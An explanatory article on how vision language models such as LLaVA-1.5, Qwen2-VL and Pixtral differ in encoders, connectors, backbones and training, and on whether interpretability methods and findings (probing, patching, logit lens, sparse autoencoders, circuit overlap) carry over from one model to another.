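# Differences in vision language model design and whether interpretability findings transfer between models

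## What a vision language model is and how researchers look inside it

A vision language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text; some VLMs also produce images. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, read scanned documents and operate computer screens. Most VLMs join two networks that their developers first trained separately. One is a vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of vectors. The other is a large language model, initially trained only on text, which serves as the VLM's backbone. A connector passes the encoder's vectors to the backbone.

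Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Researchers developed most of its methods on text-only language models, which resemble one another more closely than VLMs do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a 2025 review from the blog track of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, listed how VLMs differ and warned that a finding from one may not carry over to another. Whether that warning is right depends on what each part of a VLM does, so it helps to follow one image through one model.

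### One image, one question, one model

As an example, LLaVA-1.5-7B is given a photograph of a black cat on a red mat and the question "What colour is the cat?" In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built this model from an existing encoder and language model. It is an adapter-type model, meaning that it feeds vectors from a separate encoder into the input sequence of a pretrained language model.

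The software first turns the photograph into a square of 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption end up with similar vectors. It cuts the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels in a 24 × 24 grid, 576 in all. Its 24 layers then let information move between patches, so the vector for a patch on the cat's ear also contains some information about the rest of the picture. The encoder outputs 576 vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{576}$, each $d_v = 1{,}024$ numbers long.

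The backbone cannot use these directly, because its own vectors are $d = 4{,}096$ numbers long and their directions mean different things. The connector translates. In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, it computes

$$p_i = \text{proj}(v_i), \qquad \text{proj}: \mathbb{R}^{d_v} \to \mathbb{R}^{d}.$$

In the first LLaVA, proj was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a two-layer perceptron (MLP), which is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Either way, the connector turns each of the 576 input vectors into one output vector separately, so no information moves between patches at this step. The outputs $p_i$ are the visual tokens.

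Meanwhile a tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the backbone looks up a vector $e_j$ for each in its embedding table. The model then concatenates the two sequences:

$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}].$$

If the question and its formatting take up 40 tokens, the backbone receives a 616 × 4,096 matrix and applies the same operations to every row. But a text embedding is always a row of a fixed table, whereas a visual token can be any vector and need not correspond to a word.

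The backbone here is Vicuna v1.5, a chat model whose developers fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 2. It has 32 layers. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, its residual stream, which starts out as $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it (leaving out normalisation steps):

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}.$$

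The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes weights

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the vectors that the head compares. It then adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$ to position $i$. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, decide where a position draws information from. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, decide what it picks up there. The sum runs only over $j \le i$ because attention in such a backbone is causal: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions. A consequence that is easy to miss is that, with the image placed before the question, the visual tokens take up nothing from the question. Their 576 streams are identical whatever the user asks.

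After layer 32, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix $W_{\text{unemb}}$, which gives one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model is correct, "black" has the highest probability, and the model appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next token.

Interpretability studies try to establish things like how "black" gets from the cat's patches to the last position. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) examined questions about the colours of animals in LLaVA. In its account, the last position gathers the content of the question in the shallow layers. In deeper layers, the query and key matrices of some heads match that content against the animal features at the visual positions, and the value and output matrices extract the colour. In the running example, the patches on the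 cat would get high weights and the red patches of the mat low ones. This account is clear, but it is based on LLaVA and may not hold for other models.

The sizes also differ between models. *Pixtral 12B* (2024), from the French company Mistral AI, describes an encoder with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a connector that joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches before its MLP. The two papers give enough detail to work out what the same 336 × 336 photograph becomes in each model.

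| Model | Patches | Visual tokens | Length of each | Backbone layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 576 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Pixtral 12B | 441 | 441, plus markers for row ends | 5,120 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 576 | 144 | 3,584 | 28 |

A visual token on the cat's ear therefore covers four times as much area in Qwen2.5-VL as in LLaVA-1.5, and layer 28 is the last layer in Qwen2.5-VL but just a late layer in LLaVA-1.5. Some designs have no visual token for the ear. InstructBLIP, which *Visual Funnel* (2025) contrasts with LLaVA-1.5, is one example, because its connector is a resampler with 32 learned queries that collect information from the whole image.

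### Training in two stages

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, set a training recipe that many later models follow in some form. In the first stage its developers froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the connector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The loss was the usual one for language models,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{img}}),$$

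with the sum running over the tokens of the caption. Since nothing but the connector could change, training had to find vectors that an unmodified text model would already turn into the right caption. If the cat photograph comes with the caption "a cat sitting on a mat", the connector's weights shift until the visual tokens make those words likely.

The second stage, instruction tuning, kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. LLaVA-1.5 kept the two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second, and the full run took about a day on eight GPUs.

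The difference between the two stages matters for interpretability. After the first stage, the backbone processes images with mechanisms it learned from text. After the second, this may no longer be true, although *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* reports that instruction tuning mainly strengthened abilities that Vicuna already had.

Other developers train the parts in a different order. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, trained the encoder first, then every part together, and finally the backbone alone with the encoder locked. The first two stages used 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images, a much larger scale than LLaVA's million or so examples.

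### Five methods for looking inside

The vectors $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and the intermediate results used to compute them, are the model's activations. Researchers use probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders to read activations without changing the model's computation. With activation patching and attention knockout, they change the computation and measure the effect on the output.

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For example, to test whether layer 10 holds information about whether the cat is on the mat or under it, the researcher records that layer's activations for many pictures of both arrangements and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy on new pictures means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it to answer. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information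 may be missing or may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that every probe needs labelled data and separate training, which makes probing many models laborious.

**Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another. The clean run uses the cat photograph. The corrupted run uses the same photograph with noise over the cat, or with a dog in the cat's place, and the question is now which animal is on the mat. The researcher reruns the corrupted input but replaces the activations at one layer, or at a few positions, with those from the clean run. If "cat" comes back as the answer, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Patching in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, shows which activations the correct answer needs. With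 $L$ as the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog", a convenient score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the clean result completely.

This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide. But the result depends on the type of corruption. Random noise can disrupt the model's internals in ways that no ordinary photograph would, which is one reason to prefer swapping the cat for a dog. The two runs also need matching token positions, so both pictures must be the same size if the model's number of visual tokens varies with image size. Finally, patching identifies components one at a time, and Lin and colleagues note that a list of important components is not yet a circuit, meaning a small connected set of heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's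 performance on the task.

**Attention knockout** tests whether the model needs information that moves along a particular route. The researcher sets chosen weights $a_{ij}$ to zero, for example those from the last position to the cat's patches in layers 15 to 24, and checks whether the model still answers "black". If it doesn't, the model needed information that moved along that route in those layers. If it does, the researcher can conclude less, because the colour may have moved earlier or taken an indirect route, such as from the patches to the word "cat" in the question and then to the last position. Knockout also doesn't show what information moved, which could have been the colour or only the fact that an animal was present.

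The **logit lens** applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer rather than to layer 32. The researcher multiplies $h_i^{(\ell)}$ from that layer by $W_{\text{unemb}}$ and lists the vocabulary entries with the highest scores. At the last position, this can show the layer at which "black" overtakes "red". At a visual position on the cat, it might return "cat" or "fur". The method needs no training and takes almost no time. However, it can only return single vocabulary entries, often fragments of words, and it assumes that intermediate layers already use the same directions as the output layer. Krojer and colleagues observe that this assumption tends to hold best late in the network, and that how well it holds varies a good deal between models.

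A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) starts from the suspicion that a network packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer vector $f$ that is mostly zeros, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

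$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. For the cat photograph, one active feature might respond to furry animals and another to woven cloth. The great advantage of an SAE over a probe is that researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. However, they name each feature by interpreting the inputs that activate it, and an active feature may not influence the model's answer. Training an SAE for a large model also takes a lot of compute. Each SAE is trained on activations from one layer of one model, so the features of SAEs from different VLMs don't automatically correspond. Krojer and colleagues cite work from 2025 that applied SAEs to VLMs, so the ICLR Blogposts review's statement that nobody had yet done so is out of date.

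### Where designs differ

The review's warning rests on five differences.

1. The vision encoder may have learned from images with captions (CLIP, SigLIP) or from images alone (DINOv2), or its developers may have trained it from scratch for the VLM.
2. The connector may be a linear layer, an MLP, a resampler or a set of cross-attention layers.
3. The backbone may come from any of several families of language models, with different depths, widths and vocabularies.
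4. The training data may be captioned images, instructions with answers, or documents that mix text and pictures.
5. Developers may freeze the encoder or the backbone during training, unfreeze them in stages, or train everything at once.

BLIP is the oldest model that still appears regularly in this literature, and its design is the least like LLaVA's. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) inserts a cross-attention layer into each block of a text transformer with BERT's weights. The text positions attend to the image vectors through these layers, and no visual tokens enter the text sequence. LLaVA-OneVision stays close to LLaVA-1.5 but uses SigLIP as its encoder and Qwen2 as its backbone (*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, 2026). Its successor, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), changes both again and adopts Qwen2.5-VL's patch grouping.

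Qwen3-VL is one of the newer open-weight models. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), it has a mechanism called DeepStack, which adds encoder features from several depths to matching layers of the backbone, so image information no longer enters only at the bottom of the network. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes a model without an encoder. A single linear layer embeds raw patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the decoder trains on equal amounts of text-only and image-text data.

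| Model | Year | Encoder | Connector | Backbone | Text-only start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 2022 | ViT-B/16, first trained on ImageNet | Cross-attention layer in each text block | Transformer with BERT-base weights | Yes |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 px | Two-layer MLP | Vicuna v1.5, 7B or 13B | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2024 | SigLIP | Two-layer MLP | Qwen2 | Yes |
| Qwen2-VL | 2024 | 675M-parameter ViT, from DFN weights | Merges 2 × 2 patches, MLP | Qwen2 | Yes |
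| Pixtral 12B | 2024 | 400M-parameter ViT, from scratch | Two-layer MLP | Mistral Nemo 12B | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | ViT, from scratch | Merges 2 × 2 patches, two-layer MLP | Qwen2.5 | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 2025 | RICE-ViT | Merges 2 × 2 patches, two-layer MLP | Qwen3 | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | SigLIP-2 | Merges 2 × 2 patches, MLP, plus DeepStack | Qwen3 | Yes |
| Encoder-free decoders | 2026 | None | One linear layer | Transformer, 158M to 1.04B parameters | No |

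Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL2 and Google's Gemma 3 also put visual tokens from a separate encoder into the text sequence. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision instead adds cross-attention layers to a text-only Llama. Chameleon, also from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are native multimodal models, which convert images into discrete codes and train on codes and text together from the start. In 2025 Lin and colleagues left such unified models out of their survey because no mechanistic studies of them existed yet. The findings they collected on text-generating VLMs come from models that join an encoder to a language model.

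## What it means for a finding to transfer

According to the ICLR Blogposts review, VLMs vary far more than text-only language models in architecture, training data and training procedure, and this variety "may limit the transferability of findings" when researchers study a single model. The review proposes repeating analyses on several VLMs to separate principles that hold for all of them from facts about one. It also lists as a weakness of probing that results often depend on the architecture.

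In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raised a similar worry about neural networks in general. They wrote that the vast majority of research in the field had covered three families: convolutional networks for images, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. How far the results extend to other models was still an open question. They also distinguished whether methods transfer from whether conclusions do. Some techniques from work on transformers also work on state space models, which process text by updating a memory step by step, but the two kinds of network may still compute in different ways.

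### Four things that can transfer

Conclusions also come in several kinds, and one kind can carry over where another fails. It helps to distinguish methods, locations, functions and interventions.

A method transfers if researchers can run it on a new model and get a usable result. The logit lens is the easiest case, since every VLM backbone ends in an unembedding matrix by which intermediate activations can be multiplied. Circuit tracing took more work. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, brought it from text-only models to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small version of Google's Gemma 3. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate the MLP's output with only a few active features (48 at a time in their setup). They then computed how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. At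 text positions, a researcher can interpret a feature by reading the words that activate it. Image positions have no words to read, so they added maps of the image regions that the vision encoder attends to. The method transferred with this addition, but that does not show whether Gemma's circuits resemble those of a text-only model or any other VLM.

A method can also run without errors on a new model but return a number that means something different. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router picks a few of many small MLPs for each vector. If a researcher patches an activation below such a layer, the router may pick different experts. The measured effect then combines the effect of the patched information with the effect of the rerouting.

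A location is an address such as layer 12, head 5. The head numbers are arbitrary labels. A layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so swapping heads 5 and 9 along with all their weights would leave the model's text unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the same head number to do the same job in two separately trained backbones. But when two VLMs start from the same language model, head 5 of layer 12 has the same initial weights in both. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, which would tend to preserve these addresses.

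Layer numbers are more informative because layers run in a fixed order, but they still refer to one network. Palit and colleagues, whose work the ICLR Blogposts review summarises, found that image information mainly influences BLIP's output in layer 11 of its question encoder and layers 9 to 11 of its answer decoder. The question encoder result has no direct counterpart in LLaVA-1.5, which lacks that component.

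A function is a description of what part of a model does, without specifying where in the model it happens. According to the same review, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that some cross-attention heads detect objects and others suppress outliers, which are roughly image positions with abnormal values. "Some heads suppress outliers" could be true of two models even if the heads are in layer 3 of one and layer 20 of the other. It would be false of a model whose MLPs suppressed the outliers instead, although the looser statement "something in the network suppresses outliers" would still be true. So whether a function transfers depends partly on how loosely the researcher words it.

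An intervention is a change to a model's computation that has a predictable effect on its output. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested an intervention called back-patching on Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. They had found that activations at the visual positions resemble those of matching text only in later layers, after other positions have already used them. So they ran each image prompt once, recorded the visual activations at a late layer, and ran the prompt again with those activations pasted into an earlier layer. Accuracy on their image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of visual question answering, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma 3.

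The intervention therefore transferred among these three models. Its location did not. The researchers searched for the best pair of layers separately for each model and task, and these are the pairs they found (source layer → destination layer):

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 20 → 15 | 28 → 23 | 36 → 5 |
| Arithmetic | 11 → 7 | 37 → 10 | 32 → 5 |
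| Colour by position | 18 → 15 | 32 → 22 | 34 → 24 |
| Factual recall | 11 → 6 | 32 → 18 | 34 → 20 |
| Sentiment | 15 → 5 | 37 → 19 | 23 → 3 |

The source layers for counting are at nearly the same normalised depth (the layer number divided by the model's total) in both models, at 71% in Qwen2-VL (28 layers) and 70% in Pixtral (40 layers). For arithmetic, the depths are far apart, at 39% and 93%. The exact numbers deserve some caution because several pairs of source and destination layers fall outside the paper's stated search range, which was supposed to take sources from the upper half of the network and destinations from the lower half. Picking the best of many pairs can also inflate the measured gain if the same prompts are used to choose the pair and to test it.

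In this case, a procedure transferred. A ready-made edit is harder to transfer. For example, a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. A vector from Qwen2-VL has 3,584 entries, while Pixtral's residual stream has 5,120, so researchers can't add the vector to Pixtral's stream without first translating it. Barez and colleagues report that even within one model, steering vectors extracted from one dataset often work less well on related tasks.

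How much transfer to expect depends on what separately trained networks have in common. Barez and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. Weak universality holds that models converge on similar algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality holds that the internal representations themselves converge. The weak version has better evidence, because researchers keep finding similar attention patterns, features and circuits in different models. Support for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak version is true, findings about function should often transfer, while fine-grained findings may hold only within one model family or for one task.

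### The argument from heterogeneity

Written out, the reasoning behind the warning has three premises.

1. VLM designs differ from one another more than text-only designs do.
2. These differences change a model's internal mechanisms, and not only its accuracy.
3. Most findings come from one or two models.

Therefore, a finding may fail in a VLM on which nobody has tested it.

One could object that VLM designs have converged. Lin and colleagues call the chain of encoder, connector and backbone the most common design for text-generating VLMs, and LLaVA-1.5, Pixtral and the Qwen VLMs all follow it. Their survey also concluded that interpretability methods from text-only models carry over with moderate adjustments, particularly where researchers can treat visual and text inputs alike.

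Models with the same block diagram can still differ in ways that matter for a mechanism. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe Gemma 3's encoder as cutting an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and then pooling them into 256 visual tokens, so each token covers 16 patches, while each token in LLaVA-1.5 covers one. Image positions in Gemma 3 also attend to each other in both directions. In LLaVA-1.5's backbone, attention is causal, so only the last visual token can draw on all the others.

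According to the ICLR Blogposts review, Basu and colleagues found that LLaVA consistently summarises image information in its final visual tokens. This mechanism makes sense under causal attention, but it would have less reason to arise in Gemma 3, where any visual token can collect information from the whole image. Even LLaVA may not rely on it, since Neo and colleagues blocked attention involving the last row of visual tokens and saw little change in the output. When a finding fails in a second model, it is therefore worth checking whether it was well supported in the first.

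A difference in accuracy between VLMs doesn't show that their mechanisms differ. For instance, VLMs with CLIP or SigLIP encoders outperform those with encoders that learned from images alone, but the reasons were unclear when the review appeared. There was little direct evidence of different mechanisms at the time. One comparison found that BLIP and LLaVA have different types of attention heads, and other work found that image information in Chameleon passes largely through a single token. But different parts can do the same job, so even if other heads matter in a new model, the mechanism may be the same one in a different place.

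The review is itself good evidence that the findings come from few models. In its section on activation patching, every result about a text-generating VLM comes from BLIP or LLaVA. The section on the logit lens adds only LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, which are close relatives of those two. Most of the research focused on models with about 2 or 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues still traced circuits in just one model in 2026. Other recent studies compare six to fifteen VLMs at a time, which makes the premise much weaker but doesn't remove it, because fifteen models are fewer than fifteen independent tests if many of them share a backbone. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, for example, both use Qwen2.

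All of these studies also depend on open weights. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or activations of closed frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successors, so they can't probe or patch them and can only compare their behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues found that the open models they tested usually answer more accurately when a task comes as text than when it comes as an image, and they note that earlier research had found the same gap in closed models. The cause may also be the same, but the gap alone can't establish that, and outside researchers can't run the experiment needed to find out.

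The argument's conclusion is hard to dispute but not very informative, because it contains the word "may". It becomes useful once it specifies a kind of finding and a pair of designs. We should not expect "layer 12, head 5 extracts the colour" to transfer from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2-VL, but "some heads in the deeper layers extract the colour" is much more likely to transfer.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

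The objection that different parts can do the same job depends on having a way to tell when two mechanisms are the same. They can be structurally the same, meaning they use the same or corresponding components, or functionally the same, meaning they do the same job, whichever components carry it out. Nikankin and colleagues measure both kinds of sameness in their circuit experiments, which makes the experiments a good test of the distinction.

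They wrote an image version and a text version of each of five tasks, with the same information in both. The tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its position in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the running example, the image version would be the photograph of the black cat with the question "What colour is the cat?", and the text version would put the sentence "A black cat sits on a red mat" before the same question. Each prompt consists of the data (the image or the sentence), the query (the question) and the last position, where the model produces its answer.

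The next step was to find a circuit for each version of each task in each model. A component here is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position. The researchers paired every prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, say one about a white cat, and took the logit of "black" minus the logit of "white" as the logit difference, LD. Ideally they would have patched each component from the counterfactual run and recorded the change in LD. With so many components that would take far too long, so they estimated the change for all of them at once:

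$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left. \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a_u} \right|_{e' + \frac{i}{k}(e - e')} \right|.$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activations of component $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' input embeddings. The derivative gives the change in LD per unit of change in the activation, so multiplying it by the difference between the two activations estimates the effect of the patch. Because a derivative at a single point can give a misleading estimate, the method averages the derivative over $k = 5$ inputs along the path from the counterfactual prompt to the original.

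The researchers then kept the components with the highest scores and replaced the activations of all others with counterfactual ones. If $\text{LD}_c$ is the logit difference that remains, $\text{LD}_{\text{full}}$ the value for the intact model and $\text{LD}_{\varnothing}$ the value when every component gets its counterfactual activation, the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$F(c) = \frac{\text{LD}_c - \text{LD}_{\varnothing}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\varnothing}}.$$

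The smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80% contained, on average, 7% of the model's components for the text version of a task and 15% for the image version. Faithfulness was measured on prompts not used in the search.

To measure structural sameness, they divided the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either (intersection over union, or IoU), and corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

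$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}.$$

At the query and answer positions, a match required the same component at the same position. An image patch has no matching word, so at the data positions a match required only the same layer and the same head or neuron number.

To test whether corresponding parts of the text and image circuits have the same function, the researchers swapped them. They replaced the query part of the text circuit with that of the image circuit and measured faithfulness on the text task. Then they did the reverse on the image task, and repeated the procedure for the data and answer parts. Each swap changes which components keep their real activations and which get counterfactual ones, but leaves the weights in place. As a baseline, the researchers swapped in the same number of random components, because a swap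 might be harmless only because the part hardly matters.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between text and image circuits | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Falls to the random baseline |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Answer | 38% | Stays high |

The average overlap was 18%, which is larger than it sounds. Ignoring the correction for chance, two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 18% share about 30% of their components. Differences in size also lower the score. If one circuit is twice as large as another, the score can't exceed 50% even when the larger contains all of the smaller. The 12% overlap at the query positions is still very low, given that the model reads the same question there in both versions.

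Yet the query parts were interchangeable, and so were the answer parts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the network is redundant at these positions, with different components doing similar work. Someone who compared only the components would have inferred two mechanisms where the swap test indicates one function. At the data positions, however, the parts that process an image and the parts that process a sentence differ in both components and function.

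The same component can also serve different functions. Single attention heads often have several unrelated roles, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so one head can appear in two circuits and do a different job in each. A shared component is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared function.

The swap test is a fairly coarse measure of function. It shows only that two sets of components are interchangeable for the logit difference on these prompts, so two different ways of counting bananas could both pass. The 80% threshold leaves up to a fifth of the logit difference unexplained, and a component that narrowly misses inclusion in one circuit counts as a difference between the two. Some circuits are also for tasks the model usually fails. Pixtral solved only 26% of the arithmetic problems as text and 23% as images.

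More importantly for transfer, the study compares modalities within one model. "Head 5 of layer 12" refers to the same weights whether the input is an image or a sentence, so the overlap has a clear meaning. Qwen2-VL and Pixtral have no such correspondence, so a researcher would first have to decide which head in one model matches which head in the other. The swap test doesn't extend directly to two models either, because their vectors differ in length and in what each direction means. The figures of 12% and 38% therefore don't measure how much two VLMs have in common.

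Researchers can run the whole experiment in each model and compare the outcomes. All three VLMs showed the same function-level pattern: little structural overlap, interchangeable query and answer parts, and data parts that were not interchangeable. The pattern held even in Gemma 3, whose backbone, unlike Qwen2-VL's, learned from both images and text from the start of training. However, all three are adapter-type models, so these results don't show whether the pattern would appear in a cross-attention or native multimodal model.

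## Vision encoders

Nikankin and colleagues found that the circuits for the image and text versions of a task differed in both components and function only at the image positions. The vectors at those positions come from the vision encoder, so a different encoder could change the mechanisms found there. Encoders differ most in their training objective, because it determines which information about an image is useful to keep.

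### What each objective rewards

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. For a batch of $N$ images with captions, the first produces one vector $x_i$ for each whole image and the second one vector $y_i$ for each caption, all of length 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right],$$

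where $\tau$ is a learned scaling factor. The first term is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second does the same for each caption. The photograph of the black cat has to end up nearer to "a black cat on a mat" than to "a dog on a beach". Colour helps if another caption mentions a white cat. The cat's exact position rarely helps, since few captions mention it. The loss also depends only on the summary vector $x_i$, so no term directly rewards a vector at the ear's patch for describing an ear.

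SigLIP turns the same task into separate yes-or-no decisions about every image and caption in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 otherwise, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This lets large batches use fewer computing resources, but the loss still rewards a summary that matches the caption.

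DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images alone. Training gives different crops of one picture to a student network and a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student learns to predict the teacher's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_k(u)\,\log p^{\text{student}}_k(v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two crops and $p_k$ is the score for the $k$-th of many learned categories. A second term hides some patches from the student and applies the same comparison at each hidden patch. To do well on it, the network has to represent what is at a particular place, such as an ear. But there are no captions to make words or object names matter.

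Some developers use the language model's next-token loss to train the encoder from scratch or to continue training an existing one. This training favors details that help predict the text of a caption or answer, so the amount of spatial detail the encoder keeps depends on how often the training text requires it.

### Image codes and raw patches

Chameleon and Emu3 have no encoder of this kind. Their image codes come from a discrete tokeniser. The common design is VQ-GAN, which *MUSE-VL* (2024) describes. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors. The tokeniser then replaces each vector $z$ with the nearest entry in a learned codebook,

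$$q(z) = \arg\min_k \lVert z - z_k \rVert,$$

and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the chosen entries. Leaving out the weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{discriminator}}.$$

The first term compares the rebuilt image with the original. The VQ term pulls the network's vectors and the codebook entries towards each other. The perceptual term compares the two images' features, taken from another trained network. The last term penalises rebuilt images that a classifier can tell apart from real ones.

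Chameleon's tokeniser has 8,192 codebook entries, according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024). Each code therefore carries at most 13 bits ($8{,}192 = 2^{13}$), whereas LLaVA-1.5 represents each patch with a vector of 1,024 real numbers. For a photo of a cat on a red mat, the reconstruction objective also rewards matching the mat's exact shade more than identifying the animal as a cat. *VQRAE* (2025) attributes the weaker image understanding of Chameleon and Emu3 to both the rounding to codebook entries and the focus on reconstruction.

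Discrete codes can perform well, though. *TokenFlow* (2024) reports that a model using its discrete tokeniser beat LLaVA-1.5 13B by 1.7% on average with the same Vicuna backbone. The *Emu3.5* (2025) tokeniser learns partly from SigLIP's features, which adds information about meaning. Continuous vectors still dominate in VLMs built to understand images, according to *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026). One advantage of codes for interpretability is that a researcher can collect every patch that received a given code and look at what the patches have in common.

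Other designs, such as Fuyu (2023), drop the encoder and embed raw image patches directly. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) says this design keeps all the image's information but scales poorly to many visual tokens and might weaken the model on text-only tasks, a risk few developers have tested. NEO, the model in *From Pixels to Words* (2025), also has no separate encoder but has a reusable pretrained component called a pre-Buffer. Its successor in *From Pixels to Words* (2026) extends the approach to several images and to video.

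Without an encoder, the decoder has to do all the visual processing. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) looks for parts of encoder-free models that take over the encoder's role and, according to its title, finds them. If so, the early layers of an encoder-free model may correspond to CLIP's layers rather than to the early layers of LLaVA's backbone.

### Resolution, patch count and the layer that the VLM reads

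Splitting an image of $H \times W$ pixels into patches of side $P$ gives $HW/P^2$ patches. With $P = 14$, that is 256 patches at 224 × 224 pixels and 576 at 336 × 336. An ear that fills 3% of the image covers about 8 patches at the lower resolution and 17 at the higher. If a researcher blocks attention to eight of the ear's patches in both models, about nine remain available to the second model. Resolution is therefore a confound when two encoders use different input sizes, because it could explain a difference in results as well as the encoders' design could.

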